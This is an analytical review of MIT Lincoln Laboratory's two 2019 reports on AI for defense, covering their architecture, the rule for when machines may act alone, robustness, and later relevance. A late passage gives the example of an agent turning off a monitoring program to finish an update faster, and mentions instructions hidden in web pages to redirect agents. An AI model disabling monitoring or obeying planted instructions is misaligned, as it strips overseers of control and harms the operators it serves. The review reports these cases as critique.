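# MIT Lincoln Laboratory's 2019 Reports on Artificial Intelligence for Defense

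## What are the two reports, and why were they written?

In 2019 MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research center in Lexington, Massachusetts, published two linked documents on artificial intelligence (AI) for national security. The study report, *Artificial Intelligence* by Martinez, Malyska and colleagues (2019), came out in January. It presents a study of the field and recommends where the government should spend its research money. The survey, *AI Enabling Technologies* by Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues (2019), followed in May. It gives a technical overview of the parts of an AI system, and most of its text comes from one chapter of the study report. Both predate ChatGPT by more than three years, and the AI in them is mostly software that sorts images, speech and text after training on examples labeled by people.

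Lincoln Laboratory is a federally funded research and development center. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, such a center is a not-for-profit organization that works for a government sponsor, in this case the Department of Defense. It may not manufacture products, compete with industry or work for commercial companies. MIT runs the laboratory under an Air Force contract that covers its costs but pays no fee, according to MIT News' *MIT Lincoln Laboratory is a workhorse for national security*. The laboratory's cyber security and information sciences division, Division 5, worked on defending computer networks and on "human language technology", which includes speech recognition and machine translation.

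The ban on selling products removes one motive for slanted advice. The laboratory still has another, because it depends on government research money and the study report recommends how to spend such money in fields where the laboratory works.

### How the study came about

The Director's Office at Lincoln Laboratory asked for the study because it wanted to know how Division 5 was applying AI and what scientific opportunities lay ahead. David Martinez, Nick Malyska and Bill Streilein led a committee of 18, mostly practicing AI researchers from the division. Robert Hall, a member from the laboratory's library and archives department, searched the literature and sent the others a weekly digest. Four reviewers from elsewhere in the laboratory commented on the work as it progressed. Two had a background in red teaming, the practice of attacking a technology to find its weak points, and the other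 two had applied AI to surveillance and to homeland defense.

Martinez wrote the chapters on history, the state of the field and the outlook. Vijay Gadepally wrote the chapter on enabling technologies, Malyska the one on language and Streilein the one on cyber security. A diagram of a complete AI system, which the committee called its canonical architecture, connects the chapters. The final chapter groups its recommendations by how soon the funded work should reach users: in one to two years, in three to four, or in five or more.

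One reason for a study at the time was the scale of commercial spending on AI. Martinez and colleagues cite a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that companies were spending about $30 billion a year on AI research and development, far more than the defense, intelligence and homeland security agencies. Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and IBM dominated the American share. A defense laboratory could not match that spending, so it had to decide which commercial work to borrow and which gaps to fill.

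China was the other reason. At the 2018 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific meeting, the United States had 293 accepted papers and China had 290. A year later, the United States had 264 and China had 382, according to *AI Study* by Martinez (2019), the slides of a September 2019 briefing on the study. The study report also warns of a Chinese plan for an AI "ecosystem" with an investment value of about $150 billion by 2030. But in the passage of the plan that Martinez quotes on his slides, $150 billion is the target size of AI and related industries by 2020, so it isn't comparable to an American research budget.

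The committee contacted a wide range of organizations, some in person and others by email, by teleconference or by attending events where officials described their programs. In government, it approached IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, and the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, which ran Project Maven. Maven used neural networks to pick out objects in imagery so that analysts could spend their time on harder judgments. Martinez and colleagues add that Maven did not aim to automate weapons. They also describe how DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, divides AI into three waves: systems that follow rules written by experts, systems that learn statistical patterns from data, and systems that reason from context, which were then still to come.

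The study report discusses the companies NVIDIA, IBM, Google and Microsoft. The peer institutions included MITRE, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, and national laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Sandia. Of the 16 academics Martinez names on his slides, ten worked at MIT. Because Division 5 ran the study, most of the organizations it contacted worked on cyber security, language or computing. The committee believed its architecture would also serve other fields, but it gathered much less evidence from them.

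MIT Lincoln Laboratory wrote both reports under an Air Force contract, but they are not government policy. Each carries a notice that its opinions and recommendations do not necessarily reflect the views of the Air Force.

### What the study counted as AI

The committee wanted a working definition of AI first, so it adapted one from the Oxford dictionary with advice from Patrick Winston, an MIT professor who visited the laboratory in May 2017. Under the committee's definition, AI is the study and building of computer systems for "tasks that augment human intelligence". Its examples of such tasks are perception, learning, classification, abstraction, reasoning and action.

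Martinez and colleagues call "augment" the operative word and label the result "narrow AI". Other writers use that label for any system built for a specific task, whether or not a person works with it. A spam filter that discards mail without human review is narrow in this usual sense, but it automates a job more than it augments a worker, and the study report lists spam filtering among the tasks that suit machines. "Augment" therefore expresses a view about how the military should use software more than it defines a class of software. In that view, the machine speeds up the work, and a trained person makes the final choice where a wrong decision could cost lives.

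Artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a human's, is largely outside the study's scope. Martinez and colleagues acknowledge "significant angst" about it and cite books on its dangers, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but go no further. This was a reasonable choice for a committee that had to advise on research funding over the next several years. Their discussion of safety therefore covers systems that fail, that enemies deceive or that users do not trust, with little on the possibility that a very capable system might pursue aims of its own. Martinez does quote on his slides the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine.

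### The history and its 18-year gap

The study's history of AI runs from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think to the Go victories of DeepMind's AlphaGo, and includes the laboratory's own early work. In 1955 three of its researchers, Wes Clark, Gerald Dineen and Oliver Selfridge, presented work on programming computers to recognize patterns at a conference session on learning machines. Selfridge also joined the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, for which John McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence". Marvin Minsky, later the first director of MIT's AI Laboratory, worked at Lincoln under Selfridge from 1956 to 1960 and wrote the influential paper "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" there. Two "AI winters" followed, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, when funding nearly disappeared. Martinez and colleagues blame these on hopes for general intelligence, which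 fits their decision to study only narrow AI. Progress picked up again with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then with neural networks that learned from very large datasets. The committee attributes the revival to there finally being enough data and computing power for algorithms that were already several decades old.

The study report supports that explanation by noting that, on average, a breakthrough came 18 years after someone first proposed the algorithm behind it, but only about three years after the dataset became available. Martinez lists the six cases behind these averages and credits them to Train AI, a conference run by the data-labeling company CrowdFlower. The same six cases and nearly the same averages appear in Alexander Wissner-Gross's 2016 Edge essay, *Datasets Over Algorithms*.

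| Breakthrough | Years since the algorithm | Years since the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition at human level (1994) | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess (1997) | 14 | 6 |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese into English (2005) | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* (2011) | 20 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects at near-human level (2014) | 25 | 4 |
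| DeepMind's program matches humans at 29 Atari games (2015) | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The arithmetic is right, but six cases are weak evidence, and these six were not chosen at random. Wissner-Gross chose the "most publicized" advances of thirty years. A list of successes leaves out every case in which researchers applied an old algorithm to a good dataset and nothing remarkable happened, and without those cases we can't tell how much the dataset mattered. Even the successes are loosely defined. The 1994 speech result concerns spontaneous speech in Edge's version but read speech in Martinez's table, and read speech is much easier to transcribe.

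The choice of dates also biases the comparison. The table dates each algorithm by its earliest ancestor, although the winning program used a later variant, but it can date a dataset by its latest update. Watson's documents came largely from Wikipedia and its sister projects, and the table dates them to 2010, when the collection was refreshed. Changing that one entry out of six to 2001, the year Wikipedia began, would raise the average for datasets from 2.7 years to 4.2.

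The table omits computing power, even though, according to the study report, Kasparov attributed his defeat to Deep Blue's ability to evaluate 200 million positions a second. The report also describes AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the earlier AlphaGo by playing against itself. Its success is hard to reconcile with any theory in which progress has to wait for someone to collect the right data.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, studied a larger sample of more than a hundred computer vision models and found a greater role for algorithms. Improvements in algorithms had the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months. They measured efficiency on one well-known image test rather than the time before a famous result, so the two findings can both be true. But their finding does count against the idea that finished algorithms went unused until data became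 available. Martinez and colleagues themselves note that researchers kept adapting the algorithms in the intervening years.

The six cases show only that some celebrated results rested on ideas that were 10 to 25 years old. Wissner-Gross presented anything beyond that as a hypothesis. The study report cites the averages without that caution to support the view that a defense agency with few labeled examples should worry about its data at least as much as about its algorithms.

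### From chapter to survey

Gadepally's chapter on enabling technologies reappeared as the survey four months after the study report. The laboratory's catalog entry for *AI enabling technologies* (2019) dates the survey May 8 and classes it as a journal article, but lists only a preprint server as the place of publication.

The survey has eight authors: Vijay Gadepally, Justin Goodwin, Jeremy Kepner, Albert Reuther, Hayley Reynolds, Siddharth Samsi, Jonathan Su and David Martinez. Only Gadepally and Martinez had been on the study committee. Reuther and Reynolds had written parts of the original chapter, and its acknowledgments thank Goodwin and Su. Kepner and Samsi were new names.

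Their stated aim was to give readers an overview of terminology, technical details and recent highlights from universities, industry and government, with pointers to further reading. They wrote mainly for the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and many of the examples involve problems specific to those users, such as secret data that outside contractors may not label. Gadepally and colleagues also wanted to correct the emphasis of press coverage, which they write focused on algorithms and computing. In their experience, the less visible parts of a system did just as much to determine whether it worked.

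Little changed between the two texts. The survey covers the same topics in the same order, mostly in the same sentences. It keeps the running example, a project to classify the action in a million three-second video clips, and the same scores for the best competing programs. In places the survey is still called "this section", and one cross-reference still uses a figure's number from the study report.

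The additions are mostly references and detail. The number of citations grows from 106 to 132, and there is a new abstract. The introduction now explains structured and unstructured data in words taken from an earlier chapter of the study report. The pages on data cleaning name four tools that automate part of the job, including Data Tamer and Data Wrangler, and describe two more ways to find outliers, both from papers by Gadepally and Kepner. The security discussion now covers data theft as a threat, along with several techniques for computing on encrypted or masked data, which let a program use information without exposing it. A chart of AI processors has a much fuller caption that explains which chips can train a model and which can only run one.

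The omissions matter more to a reader who has only the survey. It omits the definition of narrow AI, the history with its 18-year gap, the chapters on language and cyber security, and all the investment recommendations. It keeps the technical description of an AI system, including the guidance on which decisions belong to people and which to machines.

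## How do the reports say an AI system works, and when may it decide alone?

The committee's diagram, called the canonical architecture, runs from left to right. Sensors and other sources supply raw data. Data conditioning turns the data into information, algorithms turn the information into knowledge, and people working with machines turn the knowledge into insight that users can act on. Modern computing and robust AI lie underneath and support all of these steps. Martinez and colleagues drew the diagram partly to show where machine learning, which is one box among several, fits in a whole system.

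### From raw data to a decision

In the diagram, "sensors" are physical devices, such as satellites, aircraft and submarines, and "sources" are online material, such as news articles, social media and the dark web. Sensor data are usually what the committee calls structured, meaning they arrive with a description attached. A radar recording, for instance, comes with the radar's frequency, transmitter power and sampling rate. A platoon's written report has no such description, so a person must read it or a language program must analyze it to find out what it contains.

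Data conditioning makes this material usable. Engineers have to bring the data together, put them into common formats, look for errors and, for most machine learning, attach labels with the right answers. Some errors are easy to catch. If someone enters a height of 60 inches as 60 feet, a rule that heights must lie between zero and eight feet will flag the entry. Labels take more work, but Gadepally and colleagues describe ways to make do with a small number of them. One is active learning, in which a program labels the easy cases itself and passes the difficult ones to a person. The researchers cite an estimate, from a 2016 Forbes article, that conditioning takes nearly 80 percent of the time spent developing an AI application.

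The algorithms then look for patterns. In supervised learning, a program studies labeled examples and predicts labels for new ones. Unsupervised learning works without labels, for example by sorting similar items into groups. In reinforcement learning, the program gets only a reward signal, such as the score in a video game. Most of the recent progress came from neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculations. Each layer takes the numbers y from the layer before, multiplies them by weights W, adds constants b and applies a nonlinear function f:

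y(next layer) = f(W·y + b)

During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct label and adjusts each weight in proportion to its share of the error. Gadepally and colleagues warn that nobody had a good theory of why deep networks work or how well to expect them to perform, so developers chose many settings by trial and error. The researchers still see a role for expert systems, whose rules people write by hand, in fields with little data and plenty of human expertise.

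People need to interpret an algorithm's output before they can act on it. A program may recognize a vehicle's make, model and color, which the committee counts as knowledge, but someone still has to work out what the vehicle means for the mission. This happens in human-machine teaming, where people and software weigh possible courses of action together. One of the laboratory's cyber security projects shows the whole process, starting with written descriptions of software vulnerabilities, most of which hackers never exploit. A language program processes the text, a statistical classifier predicts which vulnerabilities hackers will use, and an analyst can then decide what to patch first. Users also give feedback to improve the system.

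Modern computing supplies the processing power for every step. Graphics processors (GPUs) suit the training of large networks because they do many calculations in parallel, but a sensor in the field may have only a small, low-power chip. A company can send heavy computation to a data center, but a military unit may have no secure or reliable connection to one, so it needs edge computing, which runs the AI on or near the device.

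In 2018 Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, published a similar "AI stack", with layers for computing, devices, data management, machine learning, modeling, decision support, and planning and acting. It has adjacent, separate blocks for autonomy and human-AI interaction, while the Lincoln diagram places a machine acting alone at one end of the range of human-machine teaming.

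### A million video clips

Gadepally and colleagues take the three-second clips in their running example from Moments in Time, a dataset from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Each clip has one of about 380 labels, such as barking or clapping. Even this carefully prepared dataset has ambiguous labels, such as "cramming," which could mean studying for an exam or stuffing things into a box.

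The clips come as compressed files, which the team unpacked into numbers. At 30 frames a second, a clip has 90 frames. Each frame measures 256 by 256 pixels, and each pixel needs three values, for red, green and blue:

90 × 256 × 256 × 3 = 17,694,720

That is about 17.7 million values per clip, which the team rounds to 17.5 million. They give the size of the whole dataset as about 70 terabytes, which implies four bytes per value. They then shrank every frame to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes almost a quarter of the values, and rescaled the brightness to give all frames a similar distribution. They also removed frames that were all black or all white.

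For the algorithm, the team adapted Inception and ResNet, two networks that other researchers had already trained to classify images. This method, called transfer learning, greatly reduces training time. The team also simplified the problem by treating each video as a series of still images and ignoring the sound. That made the existing networks usable, but a program that looks at single frames will struggle to tell a door opening from a door closing.

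Each GPU had 16 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the dataset, so the team trained on small batches of clips. They prepared the data on ordinary processors, which had 256 gigabytes each. Training one model took about 11 hours, but they could try many settings at once on the laboratory's supercomputer.

In the survey, Gadepally and colleagues give accuracy figures for other people's models but not for their own. The leaders of a 2018 competition on the dataset ranked the correct label first about 30 percent of the time and had it among their top five guesses about 60 percent of the time. Gadepally and colleagues put little effort into security because this was a research project, and they describe no user who would act on the labels. The example therefore explains data conditioning, algorithms and computing much better than how a person and a machine would share a decision.

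### When may a machine act alone?

Martinez and colleagues say a machine may operate without human help "if, and only if" confidence in its decisions is high and the consequence of the action is low. They chart confidence against consequence, and assign tasks with low confidence and high consequence to people. Most of their examples fall between these extremes, where a machine assists a person. Gadepally and colleagues use the same chart more loosely, as a framework that may help divide work between people and machines. Neither group defines "high" or "low" numerically.

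Both groups describe the possible arrangements in terms of a loop:

- With a human in the loop, the machine acts on a person's direction, or the two work on a problem jointly.
- With a human on the loop, the machine runs by itself while a person supervises and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in normal operation. The rule reserves this arrangement for tasks that meet both conditions.

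Spam filtering meets the conditions for deciding alone. Filters are fairly reliable, and a mistake usually means that someone loses one message. A filter may also let through a phishing email, which tricks the reader into revealing a password, and the harm can be serious. But that email would also have arrived without the filter, so the filter did not cause the harm.

The consequences of deploying troops are too serious for software to decide alone, however good it is, and Gadepally and colleagues expect people to keep making such decisions. The rule does not cover the advice given before a decision. A commander who chooses among three plans is involved in the decision, but a program may already have discarded the other plans. Martinez and colleagues recognize part of this danger when they warn that lives are at stake if a system recommends the wrong course of action with high confidence.

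The reports treat driverless cars inconsistently. A chart that sorts applications by the amount of labeled data and the consequence of action places driverless cars on the low-consequence side, along with advertising. The reports call these applications well suited to automation, "at least to date". Yet they explain high consequence as meaning that "people can lose their lives", and by that definition driving belongs on the high-consequence side. They also discuss the March 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Citing preliminary findings, they say the software had treated the pedestrian and the bicycle as a false alarm, and they present the crash as a reason to invest in robust AI.

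Moving the cars under the strict rule would permanently ban self-driving cars, even ones much safer than human drivers, because any car can kill someone. Martinez notes on his slides that 37,461 people died in American car crashes in a year, so the ban could also lead to deaths.

One alternative is to compare expected harm, which is the probability of an error multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose one system errs once in a million decisions and does 1,000 units of damage each time, while another errs once in a thousand decisions and does one unit. Their expected harm is the same, but the committee's rule could allow the second system to act alone and would forbid the first. Such caution can be defended in war, because an enemy may cause the rare error on purpose and estimates of very small probabilities are often wrong.

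The rule also conflicts with the need for speed. In the study report's chapter on cyber security, Martinez and colleagues write that defenders need to respond at machine speed, and that waiting for a person to choose a response slows them down. But a response such as cutting off part of a military network can disrupt the mission the network supports, so the rule would require a person's approval. A possible compromise is to let a supervisor cancel automatic responses, provided there is time to react.

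### What makes a system robust?

In the reports, "robust AI" means whatever would justify trust in a system. It includes explainability, metrics, verification and validation, security, and a final group of policy, ethics, safety and training. Verification checks that the software does what its designers intended, and validation checks that the system performs as expected. Gadepally and colleagues knew of very little research on applying either to neural networks.

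The reports also distinguish "explainable" from "interpretable", two terms that other writers often confuse. A system is explainable if it gives a reason that a person can understand, even if the reason does not fully describe how the system reached its answer. It is interpretable if a person can understand the process itself. A decision tree, which follows an explicit series of logical steps, is both. A neural network is usually neither. Engineers can make a network explainable by training a decision tree to imitate its answers, but the tree only approximates the network, so it can give the user a plausible reason that isn't the real one.

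Gadepally and colleagues want both properties for most applications. They also say that an adversary will find it harder to manipulate a model that has to produce explanations, but they offer no evidence for this. A decision tree that closely imitates a neural network would also reproduce some of the network's mistakes.

Metrics can describe one component or the whole system. For a classifier, accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that it catches:

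precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

These numbers can differ widely. If 1 percent of documents are about cyber attacks, a program that rejects every document is 99 percent accurate but has a recall of zero. All three measure only the algorithm's performance, while a system-level metric would measure how much the whole chain, including the people in it, helped the mission.

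Security adds the problem of an opponent who wants the system to fail. Gadepally and colleagues sort attacks along three dimensions:

- Access is how much the attacker knows about the system or can reach.
- Agenda is what the attacker wants, from making an algorithm less confident to taking control of the system.
- Attack pipeline is the place where the attack happens, such as the sensor, the training data or the model.

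A more ambitious goal usually requires more access, but some attacks are simple. In one experiment that the survey cites, a sticker on a stop sign made a program classify the sign as a speed limit sign.

### How can anyone measure confidence?

The rule for autonomy depends on confidence in the machine, but neither report defines confidence precisely. It could mean the score a program gives its own answer, which is a poor guide. Martinez shows an experiment by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in which a network identified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. After the researchers altered the image too slightly for a person to notice, the network identified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

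Confidence could also mean measured reliability, which is closer to what the rule needs. But the measurement would have to cover the whole system, and Gadepally and colleagues acknowledge "a major gap in end-to-end metrics". They were unsure how to express an AI system's overall effect on a mission.

Component scores alone can't show how well a whole AI system works. Suppose a system has four components that each work 95 percent of the time, and any single failure spoils the result. If the failures are independent, the system works 0.95⁴ of the time, or about 81 percent. In practice they are rarely independent. Bad sensor data can mislead several components at once, while an alert analyst may catch an error that every component missed. Only tests of the complete system, with its users, can show how these effects combine.

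Martinez describes one project with a measure that is more useful than an accuracy score for judging the analyst's workload. A simple classifier picks out documents about cyber security, which make up 1 percent of the material going in and more than 80 percent of what reaches the analyst. But these percentages don't show how many relevant documents the classifier missed, or whether the analysts stopped more attacks.

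The lack of a measure doesn't necessarily make the rule dangerous, because a strict reading keeps a person involved unless someone can show that confidence is high. The risk is that an agency will accept a good score for one component as proof that the whole system is reliable.

Both reports recommend better testing and continued human control. Martinez and colleagues want money for better metrics and recommend red-teaming as a key part of any AI development. They also suggest tabletop exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. Such tests can expose failures that don't show up in an average score, though they can't prove that none remain. Formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has certain properties, could give stronger assurance, but the committee thought these methods needed much more research before they would work for AI.

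Both groups expect people to stay in or on the loop in most national security work for the near future. Gadepally and colleagues draw on research by Matthew Johnson, who found that good teamwork between people and machines requires each to be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. Johnson also found that more autonomous systems need more attention to this teamwork. Yet Martinez and colleagues describe human-machine teaming as one of the most neglected areas of research and development. The committee was relying on human control to make up for missing measurements, with little research to show how well that control would work.

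## Who used the reports, and how well have they held up?

Most of the documented use of the two reports is by their authors and other researchers at Lincoln Laboratory. There is no clear evidence that either report was adopted by the Air Force, the rest of the Pentagon, the National Academies or the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had recently created to study military uses of AI. Several of the reports' judgments have nevertheless held up well. The reports' main weakness is that they barely cover general-purpose models and software agents that act by themselves.

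### The authors' own use

Martinez presented the study at an MIT seminar with the same title as the study report. The seminar's abstract lists examples from cyber security: protecting an organization's computer systems, detecting counterfeit parts, and reducing analysts' workload.

Martinez also adapted the architecture for business readers in *AI: Why a Systems Engineering Approach Is Essential*. He argues that managers often mistake machine learning for the whole of AI, and he explains the same components with civilian examples. For instance, a program may flag possibly cancerous cells in a scan, but doctors must then judge the result and order more tests. At the time, he was co-teaching an MIT Professional Education course called Engineering Leadership in the Age of AI. In June 2024, MIT Press published *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook by Martinez and Bruke Kifle, in its Lincoln Laboratory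 series. The course and the book show that Martinez kept teaching the subject, but not whether engineers who learned the approach built better systems.

### The processor surveys

The laboratory also continued the survey's work on AI processors. *Survey and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Accelerators*, published by Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues in August 2019, reprinted the canonical architecture and much of its explanation. Four of the six authors had also worked on the survey. The paper plotted processors available in May 2019 by peak power and peak speed. Every processor on the chart that could train a neural network used at least 100 watts, while those below that level could only run networks already trained. A small drone could therefore use a model in the field but would have trouble retraining it there.

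Later papers updated the chart. *Survey of Machine Learning Accelerators* (2020) shows the architecture again, and *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) Update* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2023) gave the series its current name. The latest version, *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025), has the same axes and covers processors up to summer 2025. It refers readers to the earlier papers for the architecture.

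Generative AI has made the chart less informative. According to Reuther and colleagues, earlier networks mostly multiplied matrices by matrices, while generative models more often multiply a matrix by a vector. Multiplying a matrix of weights by one vector uses each weight only once after the processor fetches it from memory, while multiplying it by a matrix with 100 columns uses each weight 100 times. With vectors, the processor may therefore spend much of its time waiting for data from memory, which makes its peak speed a poor guide to how fast it will generate text. The chart also treats each accelerator separately, although developers train the largest models on many accelerators connected by fast networks.

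The study report's judgment that running a trained model does not require very precise numbers has held up well. Martinez and colleagues cited NVIDIA's T4 processor, which could perform 260 trillion operations a second on four-bit integers but only 8.1 trillion on 32-bit numbers. Seven months later, Reuther and colleagues warned that four-bit integers were too coarse to represent a model's weights well. By 2025, however, NVIDIA and AMD were selling data center processors that supported four-bit floating-point numbers, and IBM had developed a chip that could use as few as two bits.

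### Did anyone else use them?

CNA, a nonprofit research organization that advises the Navy, reviewed military AI in Andy Ilachinski's *Artificial Intelligence: Emerging Themes, Issues, and Narratives* (October 2020). The review draws on more than 150 surveys of AI research, but its reference list includes neither Lincoln report. There is better evidence that Ilachinski's work influenced Lincoln's, because Martinez and colleagues cite his 2017 report when they explain the three kinds of human control.

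Official definitions of AI are another small test of the reports' influence. Ilachinski lists six that the Pentagon and its agencies were using by 2020, and none describes AI as augmenting people. The Navy's definition refers to systems "able to perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence", the Oxford dictionary wording that the Lincoln committee had changed. The Air Force, which holds the laboratory's contract, used similar wording. This is evidence against the influence of the Lincoln definition, but agencies could still have used the architecture.

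The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which also does defense research, published its *APL Artificial Intelligence Technology Roadmap* (2020) a year after the study report. Like Lincoln's work, it has three time horizons and emphasizes trust and teamwork between people and machines. These ideas were common in technology planning, so the resemblance doesn't show that APL borrowed them from Lincoln.

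The three organizations emphasized different things. Ilachinski stressed that AI was opaque, easy to attack and likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions. He noted that a program that played Go brilliantly would need retraining if someone added one row to the board. Johns Hopkins APL was more ambitious, and one of its four goals was "superhuman decision-making and autonomous action". Martinez and his committee were closer to Ilachinski, who also wanted AI to augment human decisions. But Ilachinski warned that deep learning might already have reached diminishing returns, which has proved wrong.

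### Which judgments held up?

The committee was right that defense agencies would depend on commercial AI. Reuther and colleagues dropped research chips from their survey because these had become less relevant to people choosing a processor. The survey includes chips from Google, Amazon, Meta and IBM. But the committee did not foresee which companies would lead. OpenAI was not among the six dominant investors the committee named, and Gadepally and colleagues described it as a nonprofit initiative with a leading role in trusted AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became one of the largest commercial AI developers.

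Defense agencies also depend on companies more than the committee expected. Martinez and colleagues wanted engineers to take commercial tools such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which are free software for building neural networks, and adapt them to military devices. An agency that buys access to a finished language model has much less control. The company has already chosen and cleaned most of the training data, usually without publishing them, and it can later change the model or the terms of use. If the model's weights can be downloaded, the agency can run a fixed copy on its own computers, but it usually still can't examine the training data.

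For language, the shortage of labeled data has mattered less than the committee feared. Developers now train large models mainly by having them predict the next piece of a text, which requires no labeling because the text already contains the answer. Martinez and colleagues were broadly right to expect that a mix of supervised and unsupervised learning would reduce the need for labels. But their recommendations on algorithms do not discuss the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers had introduced in 2017.

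Labels are still scarce where the examples are rare or secret. Johns Hopkins APL gives the example of finding underwater mines on an ocean floor covered mostly in rocks and garbage. A network trained on other images may need fewer labeled mines to learn the task, but testers still need known mines to find out how many it misses. Suppose they expect it to detect about 95 percent and want to measure the rate to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. By the usual approximation, they need about 73 mines:

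1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05² ≈ 73

They would need that many again for each type of seabed on which they wanted a separate result.

The committee expected that systems able to use context would take at least five years to reach users. Martinez and colleagues give the example of a program that recognizes a suspicious vehicle and becomes more certain when it learns the vehicle is parked at a terrorist compound. By January 2024, five years after the study report, commercial models could combine images and text in this way. The forecast was therefore about right for the basic ability, but the committee also wanted high confidence, which is harder to achieve.

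A made-up case shows why. Suppose a program flags 90 percent of the vehicles that belong to a terrorist cell and 5 percent of all other vehicles. On a road where one vehicle in 100 belongs to the cell, the probability that a flagged vehicle does is about 15 percent:

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

At a compound where half the vehicles belong to the cell, the probability is about 95 percent:

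0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95

The program is equally good at recognizing vehicles in both places. All the extra confidence comes from the intelligence about the compound, and if that is wrong, the system will be overconfident about every vehicle it flags there. A language model can easily combine the two pieces of information, but that does not make either more reliable.

Explainability has improved only in a limited sense. A language model can give a fluent reason for almost any answer, which makes it "explainable" as the reports use the word. But it generates the reason much as it generates the answer, and the reason may not describe how it reached that answer. Researchers still can't fully explain how large models work, so these models are not "interpretable". An agency that required both properties, as Gadepally and his coauthors recommended, would have to exclude today's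 language models from most of its work.

### Do people make the final decision?

Martinez and colleagues wrote that the decision to act ultimately "resides with well-trained humans in the loop". Pentagon policy was already less strict. Ilachinski quotes a 2012 directive that defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive neither requires nor forbids the use of AI in these weapons.

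The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. It still requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, without approving every shot. The committee's rule for letting a machine act alone would forbid this, because a mistake with a weapon can always kill someone. Its category of a human on the loop, who can stop the weapon, is closer to the policy. But a ship's crew under missile attack may have only seconds to react, so that power may mean little in practice.

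The Pentagon was also moving toward combat uses soon after the study came out. According to Ilachinski, its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center started a "maneuver and fires" program in August 2019 that included work on autonomous swarms and faster links between sensors and weapons. The committee's statement is therefore better read as advice than as a description of where policy was heading.

### General-purpose models and agents

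The canonical architecture gives separate jobs to separate components. In 2019, one program might have extracted names and places from a platoon's written report, another might have looked for patterns, and an analyst would have interpreted the result. A language model can now do all of this and suggest what to do next. The diagram is still a useful checklist of what engineers need to get right, but it no longer shows clearly where one component ends and another begins. If the final suggestion is wrong, testers may not be able to tell whether the model misread the report or reasoned badly from it.

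Agents are harder to fit into the Lincoln diagram. They use a model to carry out a task over many steps, for instance by running programs or sending messages, but the diagram ends with users who act on the system's insight and has no separate place for actions by the machine. Martinez runs into this problem in his article for business readers, where he lists driverless cars steering around obstacles under "Users". Johns Hopkins APL, by contrast, made acting one of the basic abilities of an intelligent system and specified that the system must stay "within a framework of acceptable actions".

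The rule for autonomy is also hard to apply to agents, because someone has to judge the consequences before the machine acts. That is easy for a spam filter, which can only deliver a message or block it. An agent that is updating a server might read a file, delete a database or change who has access, all during the same routine task. Engineers could apply the rule to each type of action instead of to the whole task. The agent could then read files by itself but would need a person's approval to delete anything.

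The reports have a larger gap in their treatment of security. Gadepally and his coauthors assume that there is an attacker when they classify threats. Their scheme fits some attacks on agents well, such as hiding instructions in a web page that the agent will read. But in some incidents in 2026, agents exceeded their instructions without any attacker. For example, an operator might tell an agent to finish an update by morning, and the agent might turn off a monitoring program because it is slowing the work down. No enemy has deceived the agent or tampered with its training data, so red-teaming could easily miss the problem.

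This criticism relies only partly on hindsight. Johns Hopkins APL wanted autonomous systems to be safe from "misguided evolution" as well as from cyber attacks, and expected these systems to behave in ways their designers had not planned. Ilachinski listed keeping an AI system's goals in line with people's goals among the field's unsolved problems. Martinez and colleagues recommended research on agents that could "self-adjust their ultimate goals", but did not discuss in that passage how people would keep such agents under control.

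The committee set out to study narrow AI and advise on near-term research, which explains why it did not plan for models that can do almost any office task. That scope is a weaker excuse for the gap in security, because even a narrow system can pursue a badly chosen goal. The committee did include safety and verification in robust AI, and engineers could add tests for agents there without redrawing the diagram.

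The committee also knew that its work would date quickly. Martinez and colleagues asked for someone to revisit the study "at least every two years". On that schedule, the second update would have been due in January 2023, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT. The laboratory has repeatedly updated its processor survey, but it is unclear whether it ever repeated the full study.
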